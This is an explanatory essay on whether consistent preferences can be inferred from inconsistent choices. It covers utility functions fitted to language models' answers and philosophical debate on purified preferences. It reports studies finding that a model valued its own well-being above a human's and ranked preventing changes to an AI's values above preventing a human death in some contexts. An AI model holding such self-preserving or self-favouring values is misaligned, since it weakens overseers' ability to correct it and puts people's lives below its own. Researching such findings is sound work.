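Feng and colleagues propose that the assistant consider how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference to apply. If a much more natural wording was available, the user probably did not have the preference in mind. When several preferences were stored at once, the assistant handled all of them correctly in 24 per cent of cases with this method, compared with 7 per cent with the best of three simpler prompts.

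### Can a model put consistent numbers on someone's preferences?

Some systems do go on to build a utility function. They give a language model a description of what a person wants, ask it for numbers, and fit a function to its answers. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether any single function could reproduce such answers. (The numbers are the model's estimates of a person's preferences, not preferences of its own.)

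They put two kinds of question to six models. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other presented two items with prices and asked how much the price of the second would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If the person's utility is worth minus price, the second answer should be

(U(B) − price of B) − (U(A) − price of A).

Suppose a model estimates that Ruth would pay up to $300 for hotel room A, which costs $250, and up to $400 for room B, which costs $280. Room A would then leave her $50 better off, and room B $120. When the model compares the two rooms directly, it should answer that room B's price could rise by $70 before both rooms were equally good deals for her.

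Ford and colleagues used 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, put each one to each model 15 times, and averaged the answers to reduce random variation. They then looked for the value of each item that made the implied answers as close as possible to these averages. Their measure is the error that remains:

T = √(average of (model's average answer − answer implied by the best-fitting U)²)

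T was between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of the average price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9 and 44.9 per cent for hotels, or $104 to $247 on rooms that cost about $550. The hotel questions had a different design, with only three kinds of room, so the gap does not show that hotels are harder to judge. For every model, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that a single function produced all the average answers.

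Most of the disagreement was between the two kinds of question. In 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds led it to clearly favour opposite offers. Two booking programs could therefore use the same model and description of Ruth but choose different hotels because they phrase their questions differently. Ruth's own answers to her manager and her sister differ in much the same way.

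One objection to the test is that utility need not equal worth minus price. Someone with a tight budget may care more about each extra dollar as prices rise, so her honest answers would fail the test too. People also contradict themselves on such questions, and Ford and colleagues did not test whether the models do so more than people. Passing the test would not show that a model had understood the person either, because its answers could be consistent and still all be wrong about her.

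### What counts as a correct answer

In VitaBench 2.0, annotators first wrote a list of each user's preferences, and a language model then generated conversations and behaviour to match. An order is correct if it meets conditions based on that list. The designers gave the users definite preferences behind their behaviour and chose to count impulsive or short-lived interests as noise. A high score shows that an assistant can recover such a list when one exists. Ruth has no such list, and her sister has to decide, among other things, whether Ruth's bad weeks are noise.

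PersonaMem-v3 starts from real behaviour, but its designers chose the rules for what counts as a preference. A clear signal such as a like earns one point, and a weaker one such as a lingering view earns half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is clear and 50 if it is weak. Like a decay rate, these rules reflect a judgement about which preferences are real, and a memory that uses similar rules will tend to score well.

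Other tests check whether a system can predict the person's next choice. In one part of PersonaMem-v3, the correct recommendation is a post that the user soon afterwards watches, likes or otherwise welcomes. If Ruth wants to stop watching videos late at night but watches another one, a system that recommended it is scored as correct, even though it predicted her behaviour without finding out what she wants.

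A good prediction does not show that the system captured how a user's preferences changed. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) describes a recommendation system that divides a customer's history into months and gives recent months more weight. Customers' purchases changed a great deal from month to month, yet removing the division into months lowered the system's main score for predicting the next purchase by less than 2 per cent.

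Zhou and colleagues come closer to asking the person directly. They collected photos and videos that seven people had taken over several years, along with the owners' notes on what they had felt and liked. In some test questions, an assistant must rank several options as the owner would, and the owners checked the correct rankings themselves. However, seven people is a small sample, and a ranking that someone confirms is still a stated preference, which may depend on their mood that day.

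## Do language models have stable values that a fitted utility function describes?

The models behind these assistants can also answer questions about their own preferences, and researchers have fitted utility functions to those answers. In this work, the agent with the inconsistent record is the model rather than its user. The model "chooses" an option by producing its letter. This is weaker evidence than Ruth turning down a job, because the model gains and loses nothing by its answer.

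### Fitting a utility function to a model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The list of 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking Earth. Each prompt told the model to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated a prompt ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

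A list of 500 outcomes makes 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. The researchers began with a random selection of pairs and fitted the version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome has its own average and spread. They then repeatedly added pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons. To test the fit, they checked whether the utilities predicted the more common answer for pairs not used in the fitting.

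The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also gave more decisive answers. Random preferences among three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models' preferences did so less than 1 per cent of the time. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

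Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They also use the utilities to calculate exchange rates. For N units of a good X, they fit the curve

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b,

where a and b depend on the good. If two goods have the same a, then N₁ units of the first are worth as much as N₂ units of the second when

N₁ ÷ N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) ÷ a).

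By this method, GPT-4o valued about ten lives in the United States as much as one in Japan, and valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If the slopes are equal, a rate of ten to one corresponds to a gap of 2.3a between the two values of b, and a rate of twenty to one corresponds to a gap of 3a. A modest error in the utilities can therefore double the rate.

The accuracy test supports the order of the outcomes better than the distances between them, because it measures only whether the utilities predict the more common answer. Distances are especially hard to estimate when a model almost always gives the same answer. If it picks A over B 20 times out of 20, its true rate of picking A could plausibly be 86 per cent or 99.99 per cent. In Thurstone's model with equal spreads, a rate of 99.99 per cent implies a distance more than three times as large as a rate of 86 per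 cent does. Comparisons with outcomes that lie between A and B help to estimate the distance, but only if a single scale fits all of them.

### Later tests of the same idea

Other studies have reproduced the basic result. *How AI Systems Think About Education (2026)* used the same method on 144 scenarios about education and asked about each of the 10,296 pairs ten times. It found that one utility function explained the choices well.

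Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. For models whose internal workings are open to inspection, they did not have to infer utilities from choices. Just before a model produces an answer, it computes a score u for each possible word or letter, and the probability of answer i is

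P(i) = exp(u(i) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(u(j) ÷ τ),

where the sum runs over all possible answers and τ, the "temperature", controls how random the choice is. This is the Bradley–Terry rule extended to many options. The answers to any single prompt therefore fit a random utility model automatically, and the real test is whether the scores stay the same when the prompt changes.

The models' preferences were only partly stable. The models almost always rejected investments that were worse in every respect, and they ranked the rest consistently. But moving an option to another position could change its score, and adding a plainly inferior third option could change how strongly a model favoured one of the other two. Suppose such a change reduces the gap between two options' scores from 2 to 1. At τ = 1, the model's chance of picking the better option drops from 88 to 73 per cent, but the order stays the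 same. If the gap had started at 0.3, a fall of 1 would have reversed the order. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. They still think their findings broadly support treating models as agents with measurable preferences.

A model's preference can also be stable in one kind of prompt but not in another. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen3-4B chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Without a deadline, its preference stayed the same when the options were swapped. But when the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet, the model picked the larger sum about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Several of the most capable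 models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time, which fits the finding that coherence rises with scale.

Further training can weaken a coherent ranking. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained finished models on invented documents, a common way of changing a model's beliefs. They fitted utilities to the models' choices among 500 items before and after this training, and measured how decisive the choices were by the average of |2P − 1|, where P is the fitted probability of preferring one item to another. For Llama-3.3-70B, this average fell from 0.85 to 0.42, so the favoured item's average chance of being chosen fell from about 92 to 71 per cent. Scores on tests of general ability fell much less, from 79 to 73. Training can also move a ranking towards a chosen set of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to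 answer like a simulated assembly of American citizens, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent.

### The same choice inside five different tasks

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes almost the same way when Mazeika and colleagues translated or reworded the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options, or put long software logs before the questions. But in every version, the models still had to say which of two outcomes they preferred. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed that task in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*.

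The experiment used five contexts. The neutral one contained only the question. In the others, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The prompt included one line before the options naming the task and another after them with an instruction to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before it gave its answer. The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and together they made more than 1.2 million choices.

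In about half of these choices, the models compared countries, using a set of 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes". The two factual questions were which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. For each model, question and pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the two contexts produced different choices. They found a significant difference in 37 per cent of the 300 tests, where chance alone would give about 5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest Llama model was the least.

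To see whether any change of prompt would have done the same, the researchers repeated the country study on Llama-3.3-70B with other changes:

| What changed | Tests with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 5% |
| Wording of the prompt, with the same meaning | 10% |
| Context | 37% |

Changing the temperature made no more difference than chance would, and rewording the prompts made only slightly more. The effect of context also persisted with reworded prompts and when the model had to answer without reasoning first. However, the temperature and wording tests cover only one model and only the questions about countries.

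The other half of the choices were closer to those of Mazeika and colleagues. The models compared 50 outcomes in six categories, and the researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each context. The overall order changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The correlation can stay high despite these changes because the categories are far apart. If a model always ranks saving lives above receiving money and receiving money above nuclear war, the overall correlation stays high however much the order changes within each category.

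| Category | Average rank correlation between contexts | Correlation between the two least similar contexts | Rank comparisons with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World events | 0.96 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Powers and resources for AI | 0.96 | 0.92 | 19% |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.86 | 20% |
| The model's own survival and values | 0.94 | 0.84 | 22% |
| Animals | 0.92 | 0.83 | 34% |
| Human life | 0.88 | 0.71 | 24% |

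Rankings of world events were the most stable, probably because they include extreme outcomes such as nuclear war. Rankings changed more for human lives and the model's own survival, the two topics on which Mazeika and colleagues based their most alarming conclusions. When writing a school essay, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

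### How much do the exchange rates change?

Trhlik and colleagues also measured how the distances between outcomes changed across contexts. In each context, they set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. They then compared the largest and smallest of the five ratios for each pair. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. This figure ranged from 1.69 for the smallest Llama model to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

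The factor of 2.47 applies to a ratio of utilities, not to the number of lives a model would trade for one other life. A ratio of utilities equals a ratio of quantities only if twice as many lives are worth twice as much, and the logarithmic curve that Mazeika and colleagues fitted implies that they are worth less than twice as much.

Some of the variation is probably also error. Five estimates of a constant ratio would still differ, and a typical error of about 40 per cent in each would be enough to produce a range this large. The researchers collected 20 answers about every pair in every context, so errors that large are unlikely unless one of the outcomes is valued about the same as no change. The ratio then divides by a number close to zero, and a tiny shift in that number can multiply the ratio many times over. This probably explains why the ratio varied by a factor of 38 or more for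 5 per cent of pairs. The median is a better guide than these extremes, and it agrees with what Buchanan and Foster found about intensity in a different kind of choice.

### The neutral prompt is one more context

On average, an outcome's rank in the neutral context differed by 2.7 places from its rank in another context, while its ranks in the other four contexts differed from each other by 2.4 places. Only the Reddit post produced rankings further from the rest. This is evidence against the idea that the neutral prompt gives a model's real preferences and the other contexts distort them in various directions, because the neutral ranking should then lie somewhere in the middle.

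The country rankings show the same thing. Compared with how they ranked countries on average, all five models favoured richer countries more in the neutral context and less when writing a video script. An audit that used only the neutral prompt would therefore overstate how much a model favours rich countries in other kinds of work. The models' written reasoning in the neutral context was also distinctively formal and full of hedges. Context still influences the model when the prompt leaves out the task, because answering a questionnaire is also a task.

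Averaging the five contexts would not give a neutral result either, because the average would depend on which contexts the researchers included, just as Ruth's average depends on which moods her sister hears about. The evidence supports a separate ranking for each context, with the rankings agreeing about large differences and disagreeing about many small ones. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview also found that the model's choices shifted substantially with who was asking and how, although that test covered only a narrow set of questions about the model's welfare.

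The country study also shows that a consistent ranking is not necessarily a preference. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the life expectancy of two countries, it picked the same country nearly every time. These answers fit a utility function extremely well, but they express a belief about the countries rather than a preference between them. Any system that scores each option and picks the higher-scoring one will produce a coherent ranking, so researchers need evidence beyond the ranking to tell whether a model prefers the options it ranks highly.

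### Does a model work harder for what it prefers?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when success would bring about an outcome they rank highly. They first fitted utilities for seven models in four areas. Three areas concerned saving the lives of followers of different religions, people of different countries, and animals of different species, and the fourth concerned political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944. The rankings were also sensible in that the models almost always preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer.

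The researchers then gave each model a writing task: an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, an analysis of a technical failure, or a translation from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's text won. Each test compared two texts by the same model on the same task, one written for an outcome in the top third of that model's ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better, seeing each pair in both orders and without knowing the promised outcomes.

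If the rankings reflected what the models were motivated to bring about, the first text should have won more often. The judges declared more than half of the comparisons a tie, and the first text won 51.2 per cent of the rest, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect.

A result like this could simply mean that the models always did their best, or that the judges could not tell good work from bad. Zhou and Ackerman tested these explanations with other pairs of prompts:

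| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first text won |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a highly ranked outcome | Promises a low-ranked outcome | 51% |
| Urges the model to make a great effort | Does not | 77% |
| Calls the model "world-class" at the task | Calls it "skilled" | 61% |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 41% |
| Promises a highly ranked outcome | Promises help for a children's hospital | 49% |

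The models produced better work when the prompt urged them to, and the judges could detect the improvement. Larger differences in utility did not produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not help either. The prospect of saving 1,000 people did not lead to better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

The result therefore shows a gap between what these models choose in a questionnaire and what affects the quality of their work, though their preferences may still influence other behavior. Ruth may care more about some patients than others and still check every prescription equally thoroughly, because her job requires it. Developers train models to be helpful whatever the topic, so a model might have preferences without letting them affect its writing. It might also assume that the sponsor's promise is fictional.

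The results for harmful outcomes make both explanations less convincing, though they also count against the view that models are indifferent to consequences. Zhou and Ackerman chose outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. The texts got worse, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, so the promised consequence can affect the quality of the work. Training may have given the models a motive to avoid certain harms but no motive to pursue the outcomes they rank highly. Alternatively, a harmful sentence in the prompt may disrupt the writing without involving any motive.

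Preferences may affect what a model recommends more than how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman describe a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals of requests, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The museum question is consistent with this, since the largest models usually named the option with the highest fitted utility. A model whose recommendations follow a biased ranking can do harm even if it doesn't try harder for what it prefers.

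### What someone who speaks of model values can reply

People's choices also depend on context. Their answers to the disease problem changed with its wording, and people in the kidney study sometimes changed their answers even when the wording stayed the same. Hardly anyone concludes that these people have no values. If a stable broad order and an unstable fine order are enough for a person to have values, they should not rule out values in a model.

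Changing the task may also be a weaker test of a model's values than it seems. Someone who writes a speech for her hospital's director may defend priorities she does not share. A model that writes a video script may likewise make the choice that would suit the presenter. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a change in the model's own preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. If the guess is what changed, the model could give different answers while its values stayed the same.

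If answers in the video script are a performance, as this second reply holds, answers to the neutral prompt may be one too, with the model playing a polite assistant filling in a questionnaire. Anyone who wants to treat the neutral answers as the sincere ones needs evidence from outside the questionnaire, and the incentive test was an attempt to find some.

The comparison with people is more persuasive, but it only removes an objection. We believe that Ruth cares about her children because she gives up sleep and money for them and would be troubled to learn that her sister and her manager had drawn opposite conclusions about them, not because her survey answers are consistent. Such evidence about a person is strong enough to outweigh some inconsistent answers, but most of the evidence about a language model so far consists of the answers themselves.

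## Is there a true preference beneath the inconsistent ones?

Many economists hope to find a more reliable preference behind a person's inconsistent answers. They call it a purified or latent preference, the one she would supposedly show if she made no errors of reasoning, attention or self-control. If Ruth has one about the department post, her sister only has to work out which of Ruth's answers were mistakes, rather than count, average or weigh them.

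The usual example comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who describe a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. One customer, Joe, takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, and she would like it to be what Joe really wants.

### From varying choices to a hidden preference

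The argument for purified preferences has three premises:

1. People's choices vary with features of the occasion that have no bearing on how good the options are for them.
2. When this happens, at least one of the choices is an error.
3. Someone who made no errors would have one stable preference, which would not vary with such features.

The conclusion is that this stable preference measures the person's welfare by her own standards.

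There is plenty of evidence for the first premise. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others already had the mug and could sell it for the same sums. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, regardless of when the snack would arrive.

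The second premise is sometimes clearly true. Energy companies sell identical electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. This is a mistake because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing, and anyone can check which bill is lower. But we can't similarly check whether $7.12 is too high for the mug or $3.12 is too low.

The third premise gets the least defence. Sunstein and Thaler argue that the customers have no true preferences about the food, because the layout of the counter affects what they take. The director therefore can't just give people what they want, and should arrange the food to make them better off. But Sunstein and Thaler also want people to be better off "as judged by themselves", which seems to mean judged by the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete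 self-control. This standard helps the director only if Joe, with all these advantages, would want the same food wherever it stood.

### Would a perfect reasoner ignore the counter?

To find out, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information ever published.

SuperReasoner knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. He could calculate the right choice if there were a formula for trading health against pleasure, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. He also feels Joe's inclination towards the food at the front, and if his reasons leave the question open, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. He might therefore take cake on some days and fruit on others, just as Joe does.

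One reply is that a rational agent must have complete preferences. SuperReasoner would then have to fill the gap by picking a preference arbitrarily and sticking to it. But the director would learn nothing about Joe from an imaginary person's arbitrary choice.

Another reply is that Joe's shifting preferences would leave him open to a money pump. Infante and colleagues point out that avoiding one does not require a consistent ranking. For example, someone who never trades can't be money-pumped, although what she ends up with depends entirely on what she started with.

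They conclude that economists who purify preferences treat a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. They do not accuse anyone of believing this literally, but they object to the assumption that people can form context-free preferences, an ability for which psychology offers no evidence. Joe gives more weight to whatever he notices most, which explains both of his choices equally well. Calling one pattern of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation.

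Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. Infante and colleagues doubt that the slow system is the inner agent. It evolved later and seems mainly to help when the fast system runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

People do sometimes remove an inconsistency by reflecting on it. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices that the economist Maurice Allais had devised. The first was between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second was between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. Like many people, Savage preferred the certain sum in the first choice and the larger prize in the second. No expected utilities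 fit both preferences. If nothing has a utility of 0, they imply

first choice: u($500,000) > 0.10 · u($2.5m) + 0.89 · u($500,000), so 0.11 · u($500,000) > 0.10 · u($2.5m)

second choice: 0.10 · u($2.5m) > 0.11 · u($500,000).

Savage then pictured each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets and saw that 89 of the tickets made no difference to either choice. Both choices therefore depended on whether, with the other 11 tickets, he would give up $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and wrote that he had corrected an error.

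Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had consulted his taste in a third situation and let it overrule his taste in the second. He was entitled to do so, but nothing shows that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. He ended with consistent preferences because he had already accepted a theory that required them, so their consistency is weak evidence that he had them all along.

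These arguments show that the third premise needs evidence in each case, and that varying choices alone do not provide it. Some people may still have a stable preference beneath their varying choices.

### Can Joe's other attitudes settle the matter?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, from whom the critics took the term "preference purification", agrees that there is no inner rational agent but denies that purification requires one. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) report his reply in *‘On the Econ within’*. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to show that Joe would rather have the fruit.

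Infante and colleagues answer by adding details to the story. Joe also values small pleasures and thinks people can stick too slavishly to their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had reached the counter and found he couldn't afford the cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which of these moments shows his true self may not help, because his answer could also depend on the moment.

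Hausman's method still works when most of the regrets are about the same option. If Joe regretted the cake everywhere except at the counter and never regretted the fruit, the director would have good evidence for fruit without any theory of an inner agent. The original cafeteria story mentions no regrets, so the method gives no answer there. Ruth's sister could consider whether Ruth, when tired, has regretted what she wanted when rested, as well as the reverse.

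The philosopher Lukas Beck has developed Hausman's position into a definition. Joe's purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of Joe whose attitudes are coherent but otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones. Rationality here means that a person's attitudes fit together, however she came by them. Beck distinguishes this from the idea that a preference is rational if the person reached it by good reasoning, which raises the question of who inside Joe does the reasoning.

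One requirement of coherence, which Beck takes from the philosopher John Broome, is that a person who intends an end also intends any means she believes is necessary and up to her. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is his. If he intends to take the cake, he is incoherent. Intending to take the fruit instead would make him coherent.

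Joe would also become coherent if he dropped his intention to stay healthy, and that is a single change too. Beck recognises this problem and proposes to break such ties with commonplaces about welfare, such as that health is generally good for people. He treats preferences as evidence of what is good for someone, so he can add other evidence. He would give a commonplace less weight than a coherent preference. If Joe's attitudes were coherent and he consistently preferred cake, that preference could outweigh the general value of health.

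In the original cafeteria, Joe has no stated intention about his health, only two conflicting tendencies, and removing either would be an equally small change. The director should therefore follow the commonplace and favour the fruit. This may be good advice, but it does not depend on anything particular to Joe, since it would be the same for every customer with the same tie. Ruth's case is harder still, because both rewarding work and time with one's children are generally good for people, so no commonplace breaks the tie.

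The definition also requires some way of measuring closeness. Beck mentions, but does not endorse, fitting the nearest consistent model to a person's choices. The method of finding the ranking with the fewest swaps is similar. For Joe, this method would favour cake if the director had put cake at the front on most days, and fruit otherwise.

### What better information can rule out

*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) sets a less demanding standard. A preference is informed if a person can form it from accurate information and careful judgement about her options and circumstances. She need not know everything or be perfectly consistent. These conditions apply to the preference rather than the process behind it, so they too require no inner agent.

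Fumagalli would use several kinds of evidence to identify such preferences. Eye-tracking can show whether a person looked at all the options, and factual questions can show whether she understood them. He also cites experiments in which people who noticed that their choices were intransitive were willing to change them.

Fumagalli does not discuss the cafeteria, but his conditions divide it into two cases. If eye-tracking shows that Joe never noticed the fruit behind the cake, the director can learn little from his choice of cake about how he compares the two. She can point out the fruit and see what he does. But if Joe saw both and knows what both are like, she may have nothing more to tell him. Each of his choices is then informed, and although they are inconsistent with each other, she cannot tell from the inconsistency which one is wrong.

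Fumagalli still allows the analyst to infer a range of preferences where a single one is not available. Suppose Joe will pay up to 20 cents extra for whichever food is at the front, the cake or the fruit. The cake is then worth between 20 cents less and 20 cents more to him than the fruit. The director can't tell from this range which food to put at the front, but can tell that Joe loses little either way, and that he would be better off with the fruit if the cake cost a dollar more.

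The range for the mug is wider. If one person valued it at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling, it would be worth buying for her at $2 but not at $10, and at $5 the answer would be unclear. Fumagalli's defence is convincing to the extent that such ranges are narrow, but even a narrow range falls short of the single stable preference described in the third premise.

### Two principles that conflict

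Lecouteux, one of the three critics, and the economist Ivan Mitrouchev took a different approach in 2026. Instead of looking for Joe's true preference, they asked what principles economists rely on when they infer one. Let x C_γ y mean that a person chooses x over y in context γ, and let x ≻_γ y mean that x is better for that person in that context. They set out three principles:

- **Normative individualism.** x can be better than y for a person only if there is at least one context in which the person would choose x over y. If the person would choose x in every context, x is better.
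- **Normative context-independence.** What is better for a person is the same in every context.
- **Consumer sovereignty.** In each context, whatever the person chooses is better for that person in that context.

Let a be the context with the cake at the front and b the one with the fruit at the front. Joe's choices are cake C_a fruit and fruit C_b cake. The last two principles then conflict:

consumer sovereignty: cake ≻_a fruit, and fruit ≻_b cake

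normative context-independence: ≻_a and ≻_b are the same ranking.

No ranking can place each food above the other. The conflict does not arise if choices are the same in every context, which is the standard assumption. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev prove that, under this assumption, normative individualism implies the other two principles.

When choices do vary, normative individualism rules out very little. Joe would choose the cake in one context and the fruit in another, so either could be better for him. But if he would never choose celery over either of them, however the director arranged the counter, she may not decide that celery is best for him. Anyone who wants a firmer answer has to give up one of the other two principles or say nothing about the cake and the fruit:

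| Approach | What it does with the conflict | What is better for Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Purified preferences | gives up consumer sovereignty | the same food in both contexts |
| Sugden's opportunity approach | gives up context-independence | whatever he chooses at the time |
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | keeps both, but only where choices agree | no answer |

Sugden proposes to judge policies by how much they increase people's opportunities to choose, even if people will choose inconsistently. He does not rank outcomes. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that his approach cannot count any choice as a mistake, even when the person choosing is addicted or a seller has manipulated her.

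Their own proposal is a weaker principle, consumer autonomy, under which a choice shows what is better for a person only if the person knows about every feature of the context that influences the choice.

The director could apply this to Joe by putting up a sign saying that most people take what is at the front. If Joe reads it and from then on takes the fruit wherever it stands, the director has good reason to discount his earlier choices of cake. If he reads it, shrugs and takes the cake, he has met the condition.

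People need to know what influences their choices, but that is not enough. A smoker may know exactly what prompts him to light a cigarette and still wish that it didn't. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev add that the person must also accept the influence, and they suggest finding out by having the person compare their views from different contexts. Joe could consider at the counter what he thought in front of the mirror, and vice versa. The analyst would then inform people instead of guessing what they would want if they were better informed.

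The proposal doesn't give the director a fixed ranking if Joe knows that the counter's layout affects his choice and doesn't mind, because what is better for him still changes with the layout. It also works only if the person can be informed. Ruth's sister would like to show Ruth the two wordings side by side, but she can't reach her before the deadline.

### When both choices are permissible

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) thinks the search for a single true preference rests on a mistaken assumption, and presents those who believe in latent preferences with a dilemma. If, first, such a preference actually exists in Joe's mind, then at least one of his choices goes against his own better judgement and so shows weak will. That is implausible for most choices that vary with context. People who make Savage's original pair of choices,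 for example, do not seem to be giving in to temptation.

If a latent preference is instead what Joe would want under ideal conditions, it may have little to do with his actual interests. Someone who already had all publicly available information might not want to read or learn anything, but this would not show that reading is worthless to the rest of us.

Thoma begins instead with the desires from which people form preferences. Joe wants to be healthy, to enjoy his food and not to spend too much. To form a preference between cake and fruit, he has to weigh these desires against each other. Because the desires are vague, there may be several permissible ways to weigh them. If so, the layout of the counter may lead him to weigh them one way today and another tomorrow, and neither choice would be a mistake.

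In an article for a general audience, Thoma uses her own coffee as an example. Whether she takes skimmed or full-fat milk may depend on the machine's default setting, or on whether something has just reminded her to live more healthily. But she may consistently choose either milk over cream. Cream then clearly serves her interests worse, while it is indeterminate which milk serves them better. She therefore defends Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which leaves the two milks unranked. She thinks this gap in the ranking reflects imprecision in what the person wants, not only a lack of data.

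One could also record the result as a set of rankings, one for each permissible way of weighing the desires. For the coffee, the set would be

{skimmed ≻ full-fat ≻ cream, full-fat ≻ skimmed ≻ cream}.

Preferences that hold in every ranking are settled, and the rest are open. Keeping the whole set of rankings can preserve more information than merging them into a single ranking with gaps. In her three moods, Ruth ranked the department post (x), her present post (y) and the part-time post (z) in the orders x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. These rankings agree on no pair, so a single ranking of what they share would be blank, but the set still excludes three of the six possible orders. If her sister learned only that Ruth currently favoured the department post over the part-time one, she would know that only the first ranking fits and could infer that Ruth also favoured the department post over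 her present one.

This approach depends on separating permissible variation from error. Thoma treats a choice as permissible unless there is clear evidence of a mistake, which she identifies using two conditions from Bernheim's later work. The person must have misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and they would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. Customers on an unnecessarily expensive electricity tariff may well meet both conditions. Joe does not if he sees both foods and understands what they are.

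It is less clear whether Ruth's years outside the pension scheme were a mistake. If she wrongly believed she was already a member, despite the letters to the contrary, and would have joined had she known, she made a mistake. If she read the form and decided she could not face it, she may have made a permissible choice between effort now and money later. Her membership record would be the same in both cases.

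Fumagalli objects that basing welfare on desires does not remove the difficulty. Desires can be vague too, and starting deliberation from a desire does not show that reasoning should leave it unchanged. The second point is fair, since people do reason themselves out of things they wanted. Vagueness is less of a problem for Thoma, because she claims that desires are vague and uses this to explain why people's choices vary. If what people want is partly indeterminate, we should expect an account of their welfare based on desires to be partly indeterminate too.

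Some of the disagreement may also be verbal. In *On Sense and Preference*, Fanciullo argues that economists who infer preferences from choices and those who look for latent ones are deadlocked because they fail to distinguish two senses of "preference". Joe could then prefer the cake in one sense, because he takes it, without preferring it in the other. With this distinction, the director still wouldn't know which food to put at the front, but she would no longer automatically choose the one Joe takes.

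### The standard that the analyst supplies

Economists often prefer to work from choices because this seems to spare them from deciding what people ought to want. Kolmar argues in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics* (2026) that this neutrality is impossible. He identifies five respects in which behaviour fails to determine welfare, including how the analyst divides up the alternatives, what the preferences are about, and what rule the person uses to choose.

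All three matter in the cafeteria:

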